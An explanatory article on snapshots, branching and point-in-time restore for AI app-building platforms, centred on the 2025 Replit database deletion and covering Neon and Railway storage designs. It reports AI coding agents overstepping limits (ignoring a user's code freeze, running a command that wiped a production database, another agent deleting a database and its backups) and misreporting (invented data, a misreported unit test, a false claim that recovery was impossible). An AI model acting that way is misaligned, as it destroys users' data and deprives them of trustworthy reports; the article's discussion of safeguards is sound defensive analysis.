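# Database branching, snapshots and automatic backups on AI app-building platforms

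## Databases, backups and the 2025 deletion at Replit

An AI app-building platform is an online service on which a user describes an application in ordinary language and a software agent builds it. The agent runs on a large language model and can carry out commands. It writes the code, creates a database, tests the result and publishes it on the web. Replit, a Californian company founded in 2016 by Amjad Masad and Haya Odeh, runs one of the best known platforms. It began as a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything. Now, as Platformer described it, the user types a sentence and the agent does everything else. This way of working is called "vibe coding", and the platforms sell it to customers who have never programmed. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes a Replit promotion featuring an operations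 manager "with 0 coding skills" whose software saved his company $145,000.

Almost every useful application needs a database to store information, and an agent that can create a database can usually empty it too. Agents have emptied live databases more than once. The platforms and the database companies behind them responded by adding separate databases for development and live use, automatic backups, and ways to restore a database to an earlier point in time. These features reduce the damage, but people who build and use the platforms disagree about whether they make an agent's destructive actions tolerable.

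### A shop's orders table

A small online mug shop might store its orders in a database table with one row for each order and columns for the customer, the mug and the price. The *schema* defines the database's tables, their columns, and rules such as one that forbids an order without a price. A *migration* is a scripted change to the schema, and sometimes to the data as well. Adding a column for the delivery address is a harmless migration. Renaming the price column is riskier, because a badly written script may drop the old column, with every price in it, and create an empty new one.

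The *production database* is the live one, which holds customers' real orders. A *development database* is a separate one with test data, where someone can try out the renamed column and see what breaks. According to Replit's current documentation page *Development and production databases*, the user and the agent experiment in the development database, while the production database stores the published application's data.

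A *backup* is a copy of the data kept for recovery. A backup stored in the same account as the database may be lost along with it. A *snapshot* is a read-only record of the schema and data at one moment, such as the mug shop's database at noon on Tuesday. A *branch* is a separate copy that users can write to. It shares all unchanged data with the original, so it is quick to create and takes up little storage. Someone can delete every order on a branch without affecting the shop's live database.

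A *checkpoint* is a saved state of an application's code and, on some platforms, of its database. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint holds the project's files and settings, the conversation with the agent, and the database's schema and data. A *rollback* returns the application to a checkpoint. Under Replit's current rules, a rollback restores the database only if the user asks for that, and it never restores the production database.

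*Point-in-time restore* returns a production database to its state at a chosen past moment, even if no one saved a checkpoint then. Replit's *Data recovery* offers it on the Core plan with a seven-day *retention window*, the period for which a platform keeps the data needed for a restore.

The *recovery point* and the *recovery time* describe how good a recovery is. The recovery point is the past moment to which the data can be restored. Suppose an agent empties a shop's orders table at 14:03. If the only backup dates from 02:00, that is the recovery point, and the shop loses twelve hours of orders. A point-in-time restore might move the recovery point to 14:02. The recovery time is how long the restore takes. A four-hour restore keeps the shop closed for an afternoon, even if it brings back every order.

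### Nine days in July

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software founders. In July 2025 he set out to build what he called a commercial-grade application on Replit. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he began posting daily on X on 13 July, the fourth day of the project. The application was a front end for a database of business contacts, and Lemkin built all of it in Replit, using its database and agent, according to a news report that Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces. The agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, as The Stack (2025) reported.

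Lemkin was delighted at first. Three and a half days into the work, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, and he wrote that he wasn't even mad. By 17 July, day 8, he was complaining that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and that it had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check that one piece of code works.

He also declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody changes anything. Software teams normally enforce a freeze by withdrawing permission to make changes. Lemkin could not do that, so he typed the freeze into the chat as an instruction to the agent, which kept all its existing permissions. The instruction included the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to SaaStr's own account, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register also reports eleven warnings, but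 says they were about the agent's creation of a 4,000-record database of fictional people.

On 18 July, day 9, Lemkin announced that the agent had deleted his production database. His post says the deletion happened after the previous day's work ended, and *Incident 1152* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, dates it to 18 July. Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze, and it said yes. It said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent rated the severity 95 out of 100 when asked.

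The reply also named the command, "npm run db:push", which the agent had run without asking, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The command runs whatever script the project defines as "db:push". By convention, that script changes the database's tables to match the schema in the code, with no separate migration script to review first. Where the code and the database disagree, it may drop a table along with its rows. Projects can define the script differently, so the name alone doesn't establish what this one did, but the usual behavior is consistent with the data loss. In the mug shop, the equivalent would be an agent that edits the description of the orders table in the code, pushes the change, and replaces two years of orders with an empty, correctly structured table.

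According to Fortune, the agent's explanation for running the command was that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. This should carry little weight, because a language model asked to explain what it did generates a plausible explanation that may not match what happened. In the same exchange, the agent's output referred to the destruction of "months of work", although the project was nine days old. Neither Fortune nor SaaStr explains why the queries had returned nothing, and The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

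The setup that let the command do its damage is known without relying on the agent's account. Replit gave each application a single database for both development and live use. SaaStr called this the biggest issue and admitted, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." As a result, a routine development command, of the sort a programmer might run dozens of times a day on test data, ran on the live records.

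The Stack doubted that these records counted as "production" data and called the project a "swiftly created pet project". The objection has some merit, since nobody has described a business that stopped trading because the contacts disappeared. But it only concerns how much Lemkin stood to lose. Replit customers with paying users had the same single-database design, and the same command would have had the same effect on their databases.

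### The rollback that supposedly could not work

When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent incorrectly responded that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all database versions. Soon afterwards Lemkin posted that Replit had been wrong "and the rollback did work". LatestLY's reproduction of the post is dated 18 July, while The Register gives 19 July. On either date, he had his data back within about a day of announcing the loss.

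Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Lemkin credited the rollback in his posts, while Fortune wrote that he did it "manually". SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed the database came back from a backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", the usual term for fluent, false output from a language model. According to a report reproduced on the Universidad de Alicante blog, Replit "was able to recover Lemkin's data". TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* repeats the allegation that Replit had no built-in way to undo the damage, but adds that Lemkin eventually recovered an earlier version.

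Most of these versions can be true together. A user who ignores the agent and presses the rollback button himself has recovered his data manually, using Replit's built-in feature, from history that Replit's systems had kept. Lemkin's post is the best evidence, since he did the restore himself, wrote about it at the time, and had little apparent reason to flatter the company while publicly complaining about it. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) contradicts them all by mentioning "permanent data loss", but it is an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, and SaaStr itself reports a successful recovery. None of these accounts gives a count of the records after the restore, so whether every contact came back remains unknown.

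The agent's false answer delayed recovery, according to the AI Incident Database, and SaaStr says it nearly convinced the company that the data was gone for good. Rollbacks on Replit typically reached back no more than seven days, so a user who believed the agent and started again would have lost the chance to recover the data after about a week.

### What Replit already had in May

Lemkin recovered his data with a feature that was then two months old. In its changelog of 16 May 2025, Replit introduced "checkpoint previews", which show an earlier version of an application, and "time travel", which moves through a project's history and lets the user "recover from missteps". Replit presented the whole release as a safety and security update.

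Neon (2025) explained in a post how Replit's App History feature worked. The company runs databases on Postgres, a widely used open-source database system, and Replit's agent set up a Neon database whenever an application needed to store data. Every App History checkpoint covered both the code and the state of the database because, according to Neon, restoring old code alone will not bring back a working application if someone has deleted data or changed the schema.

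When a user previewed an earlier checkpoint, Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database as it was at the checkpoint's timestamp. Neon created the branch without copying the data and started a temporary database server for it. Replit then loaded the code and the agent's memory from the same moment and ran the old version of the application against the branch. The user could click around, and even place test orders in an online shop, without changing the current database. If the user chose to roll back, Replit replaced the current database with the branch.

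A rollback of this kind undoes everything since the checkpoint, including changes the user might want to keep. It removes new orders along with the mistake. It also erases the agent's memory of the mistake and of any instructions given after the checkpoint, such as a code freeze.

Replit already offered recovery for databases as well as code before the incident. Neon's post lists a "dropped table" among the accidents that App History guards against.

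The first was separation of the development and production databases, which Replit was already close to having. Each time a user previewed an old version, the platform made an isolated copy of the database within moments and pointed the application at it. But the agent did its current work, which was far more dangerous, on the live database. Replit may have seen the gap. According to Plushcap, a site with brief summaries of company blog posts, Replit introduced separate development and production databases in the same post that launched App History. The summary is undated and appears to be machine-made, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Replit had announced the fix before July, but Lemkin's application did not have it.

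Lemkin also did not know how rollback worked, which The Stack attributed to his trusting a chatbot and not reading the manual. Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quoted, stated that a rollback discards all changes after the checkpoint, "as well as any database changes". A professional developer would probably have looked this up or tried the rollback button.

I find this less than half of the explanation, to borrow the

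 language of blame for a moment. Replit sells to people who have never read a database manual, and the agent is the part of the product they talk to. The changelog entry on time travel would not have helped either, since it speaks of project history and never mentions data. And the agent had nothing better to go on than the customer did, because Replit had not connected it to the company's own documentation on backups and rollbacks. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's answer and found out that it was wrong. That is a sensible habit, but a user has to know that there is something to challenge.

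### Masad's statement of 20 July

Masad responded on X on Sunday 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database while working in development. He called this "Unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". His team had worked through the weekend and started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". It was also developing staging environments, where a team tests a release before it goes live.

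Masad wrote "Thankfully, we have backups" and described a one-click restore of the entire project state for cases where the agent makes a mistake. He acknowledged that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, and promised an update that would force it to search Replit's documentation. He said he had heard the "pain" over the code freeze "loud and clear", and offered a planning or chat-only mode in which users could discuss strategy with the agent without risk to their code. According to NDTV (2025), he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened.

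Masad evidently saw restoring data and preventing its deletion as separate problems. Although the restore had worked, he called the deletion unacceptable and put database separation first on his list.

Replit delivered some of its promised changes quickly. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that separate development and production databases had reached beta, with schema changes previewed and tested in the development database by default. SaaStr understood that Replit would move existing applications to the new arrangement without any action from their owners. On 1 August Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the full Replit documentation, and released a new database pane that makes it easier to tell the development database from the production one.

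Lemkin's first reaction was "Mega improvements - love it!" But on the same day as Masad's statement, he tried again to freeze the code, and the agent changed it seconds after he had posted that such a freeze could not be enforced. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. SaaStr conceded that a chat-only mode would have let him keep asking questions during the freeze, but the mode did not look like a way to truly enforce one.

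## How snapshots, branches and point-in-time restore work

Lemkin had his contacts back within about a day because an earlier state of his database still existed and Replit could return his application to it. But an agent may change an application dozens of times in an afternoon. To make each change reversible, a platform has to save a state every time without filling its disks or making the user wait. Ordinary backups are too slow and too large for that, so Replit and Neon both changed how they store data.

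### The full copy

PostgreSQL, or Postgres for short, comes with pg_dump, a program that writes an entire database to a file. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the plain-format file is a script of commands in SQL, the language programs use to query and change databases. Running the script on an empty server recreates the database as it was at the time of the dump. The mug shop's file would contain a command that creates the orders table, followed by every order.

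Restoring from the dump file is slow because every row has to be copied. Someone sets up a new database, transfers the file, runs the script and points the application at the result. The time grows with the size of the database and the copy doubles the storage, according to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms allow instant cloning of production databases for testing?* If data moves at 200 MB per second, copying a 1 GB database in one direction takes five seconds, and copying a 2 TB database takes nearly three hours. A shop that makes dumps more often loses fewer orders, but hourly dumps copy the same unchanged orders 24 times a day. The PostgreSQL documentation advises against using pg_dump for regular backups of production databases, except in simple cases.

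The standard alternative uses the *write-ahead log*, the ordered record of every change to a database. Postgres writes each change to this log before updating the table files, so it can replay the log to recover after a crash. To allow later restores, an administrator makes one full copy of the database's files, known as a base backup, and archives the log from then on. To restore the database, the administrator loads the base backup and replays the log. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the replay can stop at any point, such as the minute before an agent emptied a table.

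This log-based restore greatly improves the recovery point but barely improves the recovery time, because it still begins with a full copy. Amazon RDS, a widely used database hosting service, works this way. According to Neon, RDS creates a new database server, loads the latest snapshot and replays the log, which can take hours for a database of several terabytes. Neon competes with RDS and has an incentive to emphasize the delay, but larger databases do take longer to restore this way because the whole snapshot must be copied.

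Replit had the same trouble with its users' project files. Whenever a file changed, Replit used to save a complete new copy of the project to permanent storage, and this alone took up around half of the processor time. Opening a project meant loading the whole copy first, so Replit capped projects at 1 GiB (slightly more than a gigabyte) to avoid waits of several minutes. When its engineers tried to develop Replit itself on Replit, the slow starts made the experiment "pretty much unusable".

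### Replit's chunks and manifests

Replit solved this by moving the disk off the machine that runs the project. It still appears to that machine as an ordinary disk, but reads and writes go over the network to a server program that Replit calls margarine. The disk's filesystem, the software that organizes its files, is btrfs. Margarine keeps the data in Google Cloud Storage and fetches parts of it as the project needs them, so a project opens quickly whatever its size.

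Margarine divides the disk into 16 MiB chunks, which Replit calls blocks. Chunks in cloud storage never change. If a program alters data in one, margarine writes a new chunk with a new identifier and leaves the old one in place. This is called *copy-on-write*. Copies share their data until one of them is changed, and the system then stores only the changed part.

A small file called the manifest lists the chunks that make up the disk. To save a version, margarine copies the manifest, replaces the identifiers of the changed chunks, and stores the new chunks along with the new manifest. The older manifest still points to the older chunks, so each manifest describes a complete disk, even though the two disks share most of their chunks. When a user forks a project, creating a separate project from a copy of it, Replit needs to copy only the manifest.

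A 10 GiB disk split into 16 MiB chunks has 640 chunks. If an agent edits files that fall within three of them, the new manifest has 640 entries, of which 637 match the old one, and the three new chunks take up 48 MiB. A full copy would take up 10 GiB, over 200 times as much. A hundred checkpoints of this size add less than 5 GiB to the original disk, while a hundred full copies would add 1,000 GiB.

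Restoring takes little work for the same reason. The system replaces the current manifest with an earlier one and doesn't move any chunks. The manifest in the example holds about 10 KiB of 16-byte identifiers. If an agent deletes every file in the project, the deletion exists only in the newest version, and the chunks that hold the files are still in storage.

The savings depend on how the changes are spread across the disk. Changing one byte creates a new 16 MiB chunk, so an agent that changes a little data in each of the 640 chunks duplicates the entire disk. TigerData, a database company with its own storage system, notes that margarine also reads in whole chunks, even when a program requests only 4 KB that margarine does not already have. Replit relies on filesystems to keep related data close together, so the rest of the chunk will probably be useful soon.

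A saved version also has to be consistent. Programs write to disk in several steps, so a copy taken partway through holds half a change. When Replit tested its new system by cutting network connections at random, filesystems were corrupted "within seconds". The engineers fixed this by using the way btrfs, which is also a copy-on-write system, saves changes. Btrfs writes changed data to a fresh part of the disk, then updates the super blocks, a few records in fixed positions that lead to the current data. Everything on the disk is consistent just after that update, so Margarine watches for it, saves a version at that point, and discards anything later if the connection drops. This stopped the corruption, apart from one case involving btrfs's own snapshot feature, which Replit no longer needed.

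Replit keeps only some versions, with recent ones close together and older ones further and further apart, which roughly limits the storage each project can use. A cleaning process then scans all the manifests and deletes any chunk that none of them lists. An old version lasts only as long as its manifest, so anyone who can delete manifests can delete old versions.

Replit built its snapshot engine for human developers. A later post, *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* by Brewster and Chávez, presents it as a way to make agents safe, using instant filesystem copies, versioned databases and sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can run commands. A Postgres database consists of files, so a database stored on this filesystem can go back to an earlier version together with the code.

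Saving the whole disk suits an agent that is building something, because its changes rarely stay inside the database. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, gives the example of an agent repairing a web application. The agent copies the code, installs software and changes settings, and a snapshot of the database tables would miss all of this. For this reason, DAPLab released two open-source systems that save and restore the whole computing environment. Replit's checkpoints are similarly broad and include installed packages.

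Restoring a whole disk to a checkpoint is less suitable for a live shop. The owner wants the orders as they stood a minute before the accident, and there may be no checkpoint from that minute. Point-in-time restore, which Replit uses for production databases, can return the data to that minute without a checkpoint.

### Neon's log as the database

In an ordinary Postgres installation, one machine runs the queries and stores the data on its disk. Neon splits these jobs between two systems. The *compute* is a server that runs standard Postgres and holds only temporary copies of data. The storage is a separate system that stays in place when a compute stops or fails. In *Deep dive into Neon storage engine* (2023), Heikki Linnakangas, one of Neon's founders, calls this separation one of two cornerstones of the design. The other is storage that never overwrites anything.

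When a customer orders a mug, Postgres produces log records as usual, but the compute sends them over the network to three machines called safekeepers. Once a majority of the safekeepers has stored the records, the order counts as saved. Other machines, called pageservers, then sort the log and write it to files, which go to cloud storage for the long term. Each log record has a log sequence number (LSN), and these numbers only increase, so an LSN identifies an exact moment in the database's history.

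Postgres stores its tables in 8 KB pages, and each log record about a table identifies the page that changed. Neon stores data in two types of file. An *image layer* holds the full contents of a range of pages at one LSN, and a *delta layer* holds the changes to a range of pages over a span of LSNs. The compute requests a page at a particular LSN. The pageserver finds the most recent image of the page at or before that LSN, applies any later changes up to the requested LSN, and returns the result.

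Suppose the storage has an image of one page of the orders table at LSN 500 (real LSNs are much longer). A new order arrives at 520, a customer corrects an address at 560, and an agent deletes every order at 590. If the compute requests the page at LSN 600, it gets a page with no orders. If it requests the page at 589, the pageserver takes the image, applies the changes from 520 and 560, and returns the page with all its orders. The deletion adds an entry to the log, so the orders stay in storage until they fall outside the history that Neon retains.

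The pageservers periodically create new images in the background. This keeps reads fast, since there are fewer changes to replay, and lets Neon discard old changes. Jack Vanlightly, an outside engineer who studied the design with access to Neon's engineers, came to the same understanding of it. His *Neon* (2023) compares the design with the architecture of Amazon's Aurora database and describes non-overwriting storage, which makes branching possible, as one of Neon's additions.

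A Neon branch is a pointer to an LSN, so creating one copies no data. Neon stores changes made on the branch separately and reads unchanged pages from the parent. An agent could branch the mug shop's database at noon, rename the price column on the branch, and add only the changed pages to the storage bill. In a video, Neon branches a database of more than 1 TB in one second. This is the company's own demonstration, but the result is plausible because the time needed to create a pointer doesn't depend on the database's size.

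Point-in-time restore uses the same mechanism. The user picks a time, Neon looks up the matching LSN, and a new branch starts there. Neon's *WAL + S3* describes recovery as "branching with a different intent" and says that undoing a mistake takes the same amount of work on a huge database as on an empty one. Neon says the restore itself typically takes less than a second, not counting the time someone needs to notice the damage and work out when it happened. To help users find the right time, Neon lets them browse the tables as they were at a chosen time, run read-only queries, and compare the old schema with the current one before restoring.

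A user can also restore only part of a database. If the agent emptied the orders table at 14:03 and the owner noticed at 16:00, restoring the whole database to 14:02 would remove two hours of new orders. The owner could instead create a branch of the database as it was at 14:02 and copy the missing orders from it into the live table. Neon mentions selective repair as an option, although it takes more skill than pressing a restore button.

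Linnakangas argues that the design makes traditional backups unnecessary, because live data and history are in one storage system and are no longer fundamentally different. This helps with speed, but it also puts the database and the means of recovering it in the same storage system and the same account.

### A snapshot restore, step by step

Neon's snapshots use the same machinery to save the database at a given moment under a name. Neon's *Snapshots*, a reference page for developers, defines a snapshot as a copy of a branch with no compute attached. Users can't connect to a snapshot directly and must restore it to see what it contains. The page's sample responses show that Neon makes a snapshot by creating a branch and archiving it, and restores one by taking it out of the archive and creating a new branch.

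App-building platforms can use snapshots to give their users checkpoints that include the database. Landgraf and Soto (2025), in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*, describe a demonstration in which an agent extends a contacts application one prompt at a time. After each change, the platform takes a snapshot of the production branch and records the snapshot's identifier in a second database. This database has to be separate from the application's own, because otherwise returning to the third version would erase the record of every later one.

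When a user asks to return to an earlier version, the platform looks up the identifier and tells Neon to restore the snapshot onto the production branch. Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots* describes the sequence:

1. Neon creates a new branch from the snapshot, with its own identifier.
2. Neon moves the compute endpoint, the address at which applications reach the database, from the old production branch to the new one.
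3. Neon copies the old branch's settings and name to the new branch, so that the two look alike except for the identifier.
4. The old branch, now without an endpoint, stays in the project under a new name such as "main (old)".

An application finds its database through a *connection string*, a line of text that usually contains the server's address, the database name, a user name and a password. On Neon, the address belongs to the endpoint, so once a restore has moved the endpoint, the same string leads to the restored data and the application's configuration doesn't need to change.

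The application has to wait for a restore to finish. Neon replies to the restore request before the work is done and lists the operations still running. Until they finish, a connection attempt either fails or reaches the old database, so an order placed in that interval could be saved to the old branch and be missing from the restored shop. Neon's sample code checks each operation every five seconds and raises an error if one fails. However, it continues if an operation is cancelled, so a careful developer would also check the data before letting customers back in. The restore also interrupts existing connections, usually for some milliseconds and occasionally for up to a second, and Neon advises developers to write applications that retry.

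A platform that has stored the old identifier has to replace it with the new one after every restore. Neon warns that if a restore request doesn't name its target branch, a second restore may apply to the branch that the first one renamed "(old)", leaving the live database unchanged. Neon's *Backup & restore* also describes a slower procedure, in which Neon creates the restored branch beside the live one and the user inspects it before a further command makes the switch.

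After a restore, the "(old)" branch may help recover data written after the snapshot. If the snapshot dates from noon and the agent emptied the orders table at 14:03, the table is empty on the "(old)" branch, but the branch's history may still include the orders that arrived in between. Neon recommends deleting this branch once the user has verified the restore, because it takes up storage. It is best to recover those orders first.

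Neon doesn't currently support point-in-time restore on a branch created by restoring a snapshot. Every snapshot restore creates a branch, so this appears to include the new production branch. If an agent kept working after the restore and made another mistake, the shop could recover only from its snapshots. The error message refers to a restore that is "still ongoing", which suggests that the restriction may be temporary, but Neon doesn't say when it will end.

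Railway, which hosts applications and databases, also keeps the data that a restore replaces. It makes copy-on-write backups of a *volume*, the disk attached to a service. After a restore, the previous volume stays in the customer's project, disconnected from the service. Backups newer than the restored one stay with that volume.

### Snapshots or branches for saved versions

Neon advises platforms against saving each version of an application as a branch, even though a branch, like a snapshot, captures the schema and data at one moment. Each new branch has its own connection string, so the platform would have to reconfigure the application each time a user switched versions. Neon also won't delete a branch while another branch created from it exists, which makes a long series of versions difficult to clean up. Snapshots avoid this problem because users can delete them even after restoring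 from them.

A platform can also record only the time of each version and use point-in-time restore to go back. Dyad, an app builder, did this in its first integration with Neon, before the snapshot commands were available. According to Neon, Dyad's developers planned to switch to snapshots so that users could go back and then forward again without losing the versions in between. Point-in-time restore is also limited to the project's history window, while a manual snapshot lasts until someone deletes it or it reaches any expiry date its creator set.

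Neon suggests taking a snapshot at the start of each agent session, before a schema change, after a successful operation, and whenever the user asks for one. Branches are for work in progress. A migration that might destroy the price column should run on a branch first, where the agent can check the result. A snapshot of production taken just before the real migration makes it possible to restore the data if the test missed something.

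### Limits and prices

Until recently, Neon's snapshot limits made its advice hard to follow. When it presented the beta version of its snapshot page in October 2025, Neon (2025) allowed one snapshot on the free plan and ten on paid plans. A platform that took a snapshot after every prompt would have reached the paid limit at the tenth prompt. In May 2026, Neon raised the paid limit to 100 manual snapshots per project, but the free plan still allows only one. Daily, weekly or monthly scheduled snapshots don't count toward the 100. Neon keeps them for at most 35 days, except for the latest one, which it keeps while the schedule is active. Some of Neon's reference pages still give the old limit of ten.

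Neon charges $0.09 per gigabyte per month for snapshot storage. It bills every manual snapshot at the full size of the database, although the snapshots share most of their data. Keeping 100 manual snapshots of a 10 GB database therefore costs 100 × 10 × $0.09, or $90 a month, even if the agent changed only a few rows between snapshots. For scheduled snapshots, Neon charges for the full size once and then only for the changes. Railway charges for a backup's data only if no other backup or live volume shares it.

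The change history used for point-in-time restore is priced separately, at $0.20 per gigabyte per month on paid plans, according to Neon's *Which managed Postgres providers include point-in-time recovery*. If the mug shop produced 1 GB of changes a day and kept seven days of history, it would pay about $1.40 a month. A database that changes little can cost less to protect, even with a long history, than a small one with many manual snapshots.

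None of these features replaces a copy kept somewhere else, which is usually made with pg_dump. Neon's documentation links to guides for scheduling dumps to an Amazon S3 bucket. Each dump covers one database on one branch, so a project with several databases or branches needs several dumps. Restoring from a dump is slow because it copies the whole database, but the file doesn't depend on Neon's storage or the customer's Neon account.

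The following table compares the four methods, with Neon's rules and prices as of September 2026.

| | What it captures | Where it lies | What it costs | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The schema and data of a root branch (one without a parent, usually production) at one moment | In Neon's storage, in the same project as the database | $0.09 per GB per month, at full size for manual snapshots | Recover later changes, or come back after someone deletes it |
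| Branch | The schema and data at the moment of branching, plus any changes made on the branch | In Neon's storage, sharing unchanged data with its parent | Compute while it runs, plus storage for its changes or its full size, whichever is lower | Keep the application's connection string unless the endpoint moves to it |
| Point-in-time restore | Every change to a root branch within the history window | In Neon's storage, as change history | $0.20 per GB of change history per month on paid plans | Reach beyond the history window, or work on a child branch |
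| Off-site backup | One database at the time of the dump | In a separate account, such as a bucket at Amazon | Storage for a full copy, plus the time to make and reload it | Recover anything after the last dump, or restore a large database quickly |

Neon suggests combining the methods to save money. A customer who only needs to undo recent accidents can keep the history window at one day and rely on snapshots for anything older. This works well for accidents noticed the same day. But if a migration corrupts a column and nobody notices for a week, the customer can return only to the last snapshot taken before the migration.

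## Three views of what data recovery achieves

Lemkin got his contacts back, but Masad still called the deletion unacceptable. People who agree on how the storage works disagree about how much freedom it justifies giving an agent. Three positions recur in writing by the platforms, database companies and their customers. The *undo view* holds that mistakes are tolerable if anyone can reverse them easily. The *separation view* holds that an agent should never be able to change live data. The *enforcement view* holds that recovery only limits a loss, and that the permissions and interfaces through which agents act should prevent it.

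### Undo

According to Neon, as agents write code, run migrations and modify data, users wonder what happens if the agent breaks something and how they would reverse it. The undo view is meant to address this fear, and Neon offers checkpoints, previews and restores as its answer. Neon makes a stronger claim on its page for companies that build agent platforms. There it says that vibe coders constantly move between versions and sometimes break things, and promises that branching and snapshots turn this into "a feature, not a risk".

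The slogan has a decent argument behind it. Without undo, someone has to judge a change before it happens, and most customers of these platforms can't. The owner of the mug shop has never read a migration script, but he can open the shop after a change and see that the prices are gone. Easy undo lets him wait until then to decide whether to keep the change. Lemkin had more reason than most to distrust the feature, but he came to rely on it. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he calls rolling back often the best tool when an agent goes wrong, and suspects that anyone who does it less than once a day during active development is using the platform badly.

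Railway applies the idea to its whole service. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes the company's philosophy as one "where every action is undo-able". The design rule is to make destruction slow and recovery fast. When a customer deletes a volume, Railway performs a *soft delete*, which means it waits 48 hours before erasing anything and the customer can cancel in the meantime. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, gave a good reason for such delays. People sometimes delete things they meant to keep, however many times they are asked to confirm, so it is better to queue the deletion for a few hours and let them cancel it. Keeping the data that long costs almost nothing, and customers are happy even when the mistake was entirely their own.

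Replit's engineers Brewster and Chávez argue more narrowly that the platform can relax an agent's guardrails while the agent works in a disposable copy of the database. If the agent drops the orders table there, the owner throws the copy away and loses a few minutes of computing. This claim is much safer than Neon's or Railway's because no real orders depend on the copy.

Written out, the broad version needs more premises than its holders usually state:

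1. Agents will sometimes make destructive mistakes, whatever their instructions.
2. For every change an agent can make, an earlier state survives, and the agent can't destroy it.
3. Someone notices the mistake while that earlier state still exists.
4. Going back costs little compared with what people gain by letting the agent work freely.
5. Therefore agents may experiment, and their mistakes are tolerable.

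The vendors mostly argue for the fourth premise. The second is harder to defend if it covers "every action". Until a customer lost a database in April 2026, Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard waited 48 hours. Railway has since closed that gap, but restoring data can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. According to SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents*, the company's marketing agent sends email campaigns by itself.

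Abdelwahab's own description of agents also casts doubt on the third premise. He writes that a person who realizes he has made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse as it tries to repair the first error. A human therefore has to notice the mistake, and may be slow to do so. SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* describes a valuation calculator in which an agent's rounding error skewed results for deals under $5 million by 37%. The error took three weeks to catch because it appeared only with unusual deals. No data disappeared in that case, but a migration that misrounded stored prices could go unnoticed just as long, and Replit's Core plan keeps seven days of production history.

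### Separation

Masad took the separation view when he vowed to prevent such deletions "categorically". He was promising no deletions by this route, rather than fewer deletions or shorter outages.

Replit's current rule matches the promise. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can't modify the production database. For most applications, it can read live data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. Users who want to edit live records by hand must turn on editing first. Under this rule, the command that emptied Lemkin's tables would have run on test data. SaaStr agreed that separating development from production would have prevented the deletion, and called this separation non-negotiable for business software.

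Some Hacker News commenters argued for prevention even when a restore works. One wrote, "Never ever ever give an LLM access to something you can't afford to break." Another, maxbond, reasoned that a language model can in principle produce any sequence of commands, so any failure that no engineering control blocks will happen eventually. Instructions in a prompt are only an administrative control: they tell the model what not to do but can't stop it from doing it.

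A third commenter objected that by the same logic one should expect the ceiling to collapse, since its molecules also move at random. The objection is partly fair because the risk depends on how probable the bad sequence is, and maxbond conceded that the claim isn't literally true of real models but kept it as a working rule. The rule still makes sense for a platform because it hosts so many sessions. If one session in 10,000 ended in a destructive command, a user could build several applications without seeing one, while a company that hosted a million sessions would expect a hundred.

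An agent can damage only the data it can change, and in a separated application it can change only test data. So it can't damage customers' data, however badly it behaves. This view requires much less of the user than the undo view does, because nobody has to notice damage in time or know that a rollback exists. But the argument fails if there is even one route from the development side to the live data. Replit documents such a route, since publishing an application applies the agent's structural changes to the production database once the user has approved them.

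The view also applies only to agents that can do their work without live data. An agent can build a shop using invented orders, but it needs real orders to run one. SaaStr's customer success agent, Qbee, looks after more than 100 event sponsors, and SaaStr's *I Vibe Coded 10 Apps Used Almost a Million Times* lists contracts, deliverables and communications among the things Qbee handles. The agent couldn't do this work with test data. Banning live access for such agents would amount to banning the agents, so the question is which live actions to allow.

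### Enforcement

Jer Crane reached the enforcement view the hard way. He founded PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and in April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database and the backups in Railway's care, which Railway later recovered. The agent used a *token*, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on an account through a programming interface, or API. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane sets out five things that he thinks a vendor should have in place before it connects agents to an API with destructive commands:

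1. Destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email.
2. Customers can limit a token by operation, by environment and by resource.
3. Backups of a volume live outside that volume, in a different *blast radius*. The term means everything that a single action can damage.
4. Vendors publish commitments on recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible.
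5. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor gives its model, is never the only layer of safety.

Crane makes the last demand because, he argues, system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", so enforcement has to be built into the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions. His third and fourth demands concern recovery, so he clearly wants good backups, but he denies that having them excuses a failure to meet the other demands.

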